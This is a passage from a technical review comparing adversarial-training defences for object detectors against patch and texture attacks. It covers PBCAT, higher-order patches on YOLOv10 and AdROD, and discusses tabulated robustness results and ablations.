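The squares that remain cover the same total area as one AdvPatch patch, but they can be scattered over a region twice as large.

Earlier patch training for classifiers searched for the best patch position by trial and error, which requires a lot of computation when an image has many objects. According to the appendix to *PBCAT*, one such method needs $n \times k \times (1+t)$ passes through the network for $n$ objects, $k$ attack steps and $t$ candidate positions. Seven objects, ten steps and four positions would take 350 passes. PBCAT uses FreeAT ("free" adversarial training), which builds the attack from the gradients already computed for the weight update, so a single forward and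 backward pass updates the patches, the faint noise and the weights. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for full-image training.

### Results on patches and textures

Li, Zhu and colleagues trained three detectors on COCO and attacked each with full access to the model. They tested AdvPatch on photographs from the INRIA Person dataset and the two textures on rendered scenes. The table gives AP50 for detecting people. "Full image" means total-loss training with Li, Chen and Hu's recipe.

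| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | clean images | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | full image | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | clean images | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | full image | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | clean images | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | full image | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
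| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT scores highest in every column for every detector, even though the training patches look nothing like the printed patterns. It reduces accuracy only slightly on people without patches. On clean INRIA photographs, Faster R-CNN scores 95.4 with PBCAT and 96.2 with ordinary training.

Full-image training is much less reliable. It helps Faster R-CNN against all three attacks, but gives DN-DETR no protection against textures. It lowers FCOS's score under AdvPatch by 24 points compared with ordinary training, and Li, Zhu and colleagues don't explain why.

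The full-image-trained Faster R-CNN scored 30.5 and 39.6 points under the two textures here, but only 5.97 against the texture made by Zhang, Hu and colleagues. Both groups used weights released by Li, Chen and Hu. The attack probably explains the difference, since Zhang, Hu and colleagues optimised every pixel of the clothing without requiring a repeated tile or a camouflage pattern. *PBCAT* includes no test against such an unrestricted texture, so its score of 60.2 may also overstate how well the detector would do against a less restricted attacker.

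PBCAT's advantage also shrank on a simpler test. Li, Zhu and colleagues ran PGD inside a small square on each object in COCO and averaged AP50 over all classes. PBCAT beat full-image training by 37.8 to 30.7 on Faster R-CNN, but by about a point on FCOS and less than a point on DN-DETR. The team had trained those two detectors with weaker patches, whose pixel changes were limited to 32.

### Which part of PBCAT does the work?

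The next table compares versions of the training attack on Faster R-CNN. The first two rows repeat results from the table above.

| Perturbation in training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| full image | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| solid square patch | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| solid square patch and full image | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| random half of the small squares, and full image | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
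| half with the largest gradients, and full image | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training on solid patches alone did not help against AdvPatch, even though AdvPatch is also a solid patch. This may be because AdvPatch is stronger, since its pattern can change pixel values by far more than 64. Adding the faint full-image perturbation to the training raised the score under AdvPatch from 35.4 to 72.8.

Solid patches combined with full-image noise did worse against both textures than full-image noise alone. The large improvement on textures came only when the trainer broke the patch up and kept the parts with the largest gradients. (The last row gives 63.3 for AdvTexture, while the paper's main comparison gives 60.2 for the same method.)

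Other changes to the shape had similarly large effects. Keeping 70 per cent of the small squares instead of half lowered the AdvTexture score from 60.2 to 19.0. Choosing individual pixels instead of squares lowered it to 20.4, but raised the AdvCaT score to 59.4. With 16 squares instead of 64, doubling the patch's side length lowered the AdvTexture score from 50.8 to 24.6. Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a large, strong patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

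All these versions raised the same total loss, so the shape of the perturbation can change robustness by 40 points or more even when the loss is the same. The scores vary enough that the exact settings may not suit another detector. If Li, Zhu and colleagues chose their settings from these same tests, the published results are also somewhat optimistic.

### Alternating between new patches and new detectors

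A trainer can also make patches in advance and paste them into the training images. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, repeated this over several rounds with YOLOv10. They optimised a "first-order" patch against the ordinary detector, trained a detector on images with that patch, and then optimised a second-order patch against the new detector. They continued up to fifth-order detectors and sixth-order patches.

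The patch's loss combines the detector's confidence that a person is present with penalties for rough texture and impossible colours. YOLOv10 has no objectness score, so Bayer and colleagues used the person-class confidence before it was converted to a probability. During training, each person had a 25 per cent chance of receiving a patch. A higher chance might train the detector to treat the patch as part of a person.

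They trained with one or three new patches per round, with and without the patches from earlier rounds. They measured the COCO average for people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary detector scored 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with plain grey squares in place of patches, so covering part of the person accounts for 0.07 of any drop in score.

When each training round used one new patch and no old ones, adversarial patches lowered the score by a further 0.10 on average. With three new patches and no old ones, each detector resisted the patches it had just trained on, but the next round's detector did worse against them. Including all earlier patches in training prevented this.

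Bayer and colleagues then tested the patches on 21 ordinary YOLO detectors, versions 9 to 12, that had not been trained on patches. When the training sets had included all earlier patches, later patches tended to do more damage, although the trend was uneven. When the training sets had included only the newest patches, second-order patches did more damage than first-order ones, but after that, patches tended to become weaker. Bayer and colleagues suggest that the early detectors may still have resembled ordinary ones internally, so patches made for them transferred better.

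Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough, because a new patch still lowered the score of every trained detector below its score with grey squares. But their method is a weak form of adversarial training, because the patches stayed fixed for 100 passes through COCO and even the largest training set contained only 15 of them by the fifth round. PBCAT keeps updating its patches as the detector changes. Bayer and colleagues' method is too slow to do this, since each patch took about 3.5 hours to make.

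Training on a small set of patches is known to limit a detector's robustness. *IPG* (2025) warns that patches tend to have particular positions and shapes, so a detector may become robust only to those it has seen. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) introduces a dataset with 94 types of patch, which improved existing defences by 15.09 AP50 points.

### Patches on the wrong kind of object

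Wu and colleagues examined what happens when the attacked object changes. Their defence, AdROD, trains only on clean images and generates a varying group of detectors for each frame, so an attacker can't know which detectors to fool. For comparison, they trained one YOLO detector on patched stop signs and another on patched people.

The table shows the *attack success rate*, the percentage of images in which the detector missed the object, mislabeled it or placed its box badly. A lower rate is better for the defender. The attacker made all the patches to fool the undefended detector.

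| Object | Patch attack | Undefended | Trained on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | RP2 | 70.1 | 15.3 | 18.0 |
| Stop sign | FTE | 85.1 | 18.7 | 21.8 |
| Stop sign | SysAdv | 72.8 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Stop sign | SysAdv, smooth | 37.5 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| Person | rectangle | 68.5 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
| Person | square | 58.7 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
| Traffic light | flush | 44.3 | 23.4 | 9.6 |
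| Traffic light | wide | 72.9 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| Car | fixed position | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |
| Car | free position | 86.8 | 50.4 | 28.8 |

Training on stop signs cut the success of the four stop-sign attacks by about three quarters and outperformed AdROD against all of them. It cut the success of attacks on traffic light and car detection by a third to a half, but gave no protection against attacks on person detection. The square patch succeeded more often against the trained detector than the undefended one.

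Training on people transferred poorly to stop signs. In an outdoor test with a printed patch on a stop sign, AdROD performed about as well as the detector trained on stop signs and substantially better than the one trained on people.

Wu and colleagues also covered the whole stop sign with a semi-transparent pattern. Both baseline detectors had been trained on solid patches, and the person-trained one did noticeably worse than the stop-sign-trained one. Wu and colleagues attribute this to mismatches in both object class and patch type. But the patch type was mismatched for both detectors, so the gap between them is better evidence about object class, unless the two sets of training patches also differed in other ways.

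Of these experiments, this overlay test comes closest to showing whether training on patches protects against full-image perturbations. At overlay opacities of 0.3 or less, AdROD beat the stop-sign-trained detector, which had done better against solid patches. But the overlay covers only one sign, so it is not a full-image perturbation with a small budget. Neither *PBCAT* nor the study of higher-order patches reports a test against such perturbations.

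### Is the shape or the loss responsible?

Anyone who expects attacks with patches on people should evidently train the detector on such patches, varying their position and pattern. The results are much less clear about which loss those patches should raise. Training can give some protection without matching the attack's loss, since PBCAT raises the total loss in training yet protects against AdvPatch, which lowers only the detection score. Matching the loss isn't enough for full protection, though. Bayer and colleagues used the same confidence-based loss for their training and test patches, but their detectors remained vulnerable to new ones.

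In *PBCAT*, a Faster R-CNN trained with MTD scored 1.4 under AdvTexture, compared with 30.5 for one trained on full-image total-loss attacks. The loss may not explain the whole gap, because the MTD version did not start from a robust backbone, and starting from one made a large difference in Li, Chen and Hu's tests.

None of these experiments changes the loss while keeping the perturbation's shape fixed. A future experiment could do so by keeping PBCAT's patches and noise but computing them from the classification loss, the box-regression loss and the total loss in turn. This would take more compute than PBCAT, because each step would need a second backward pass when the attack and the weight update use different losses.
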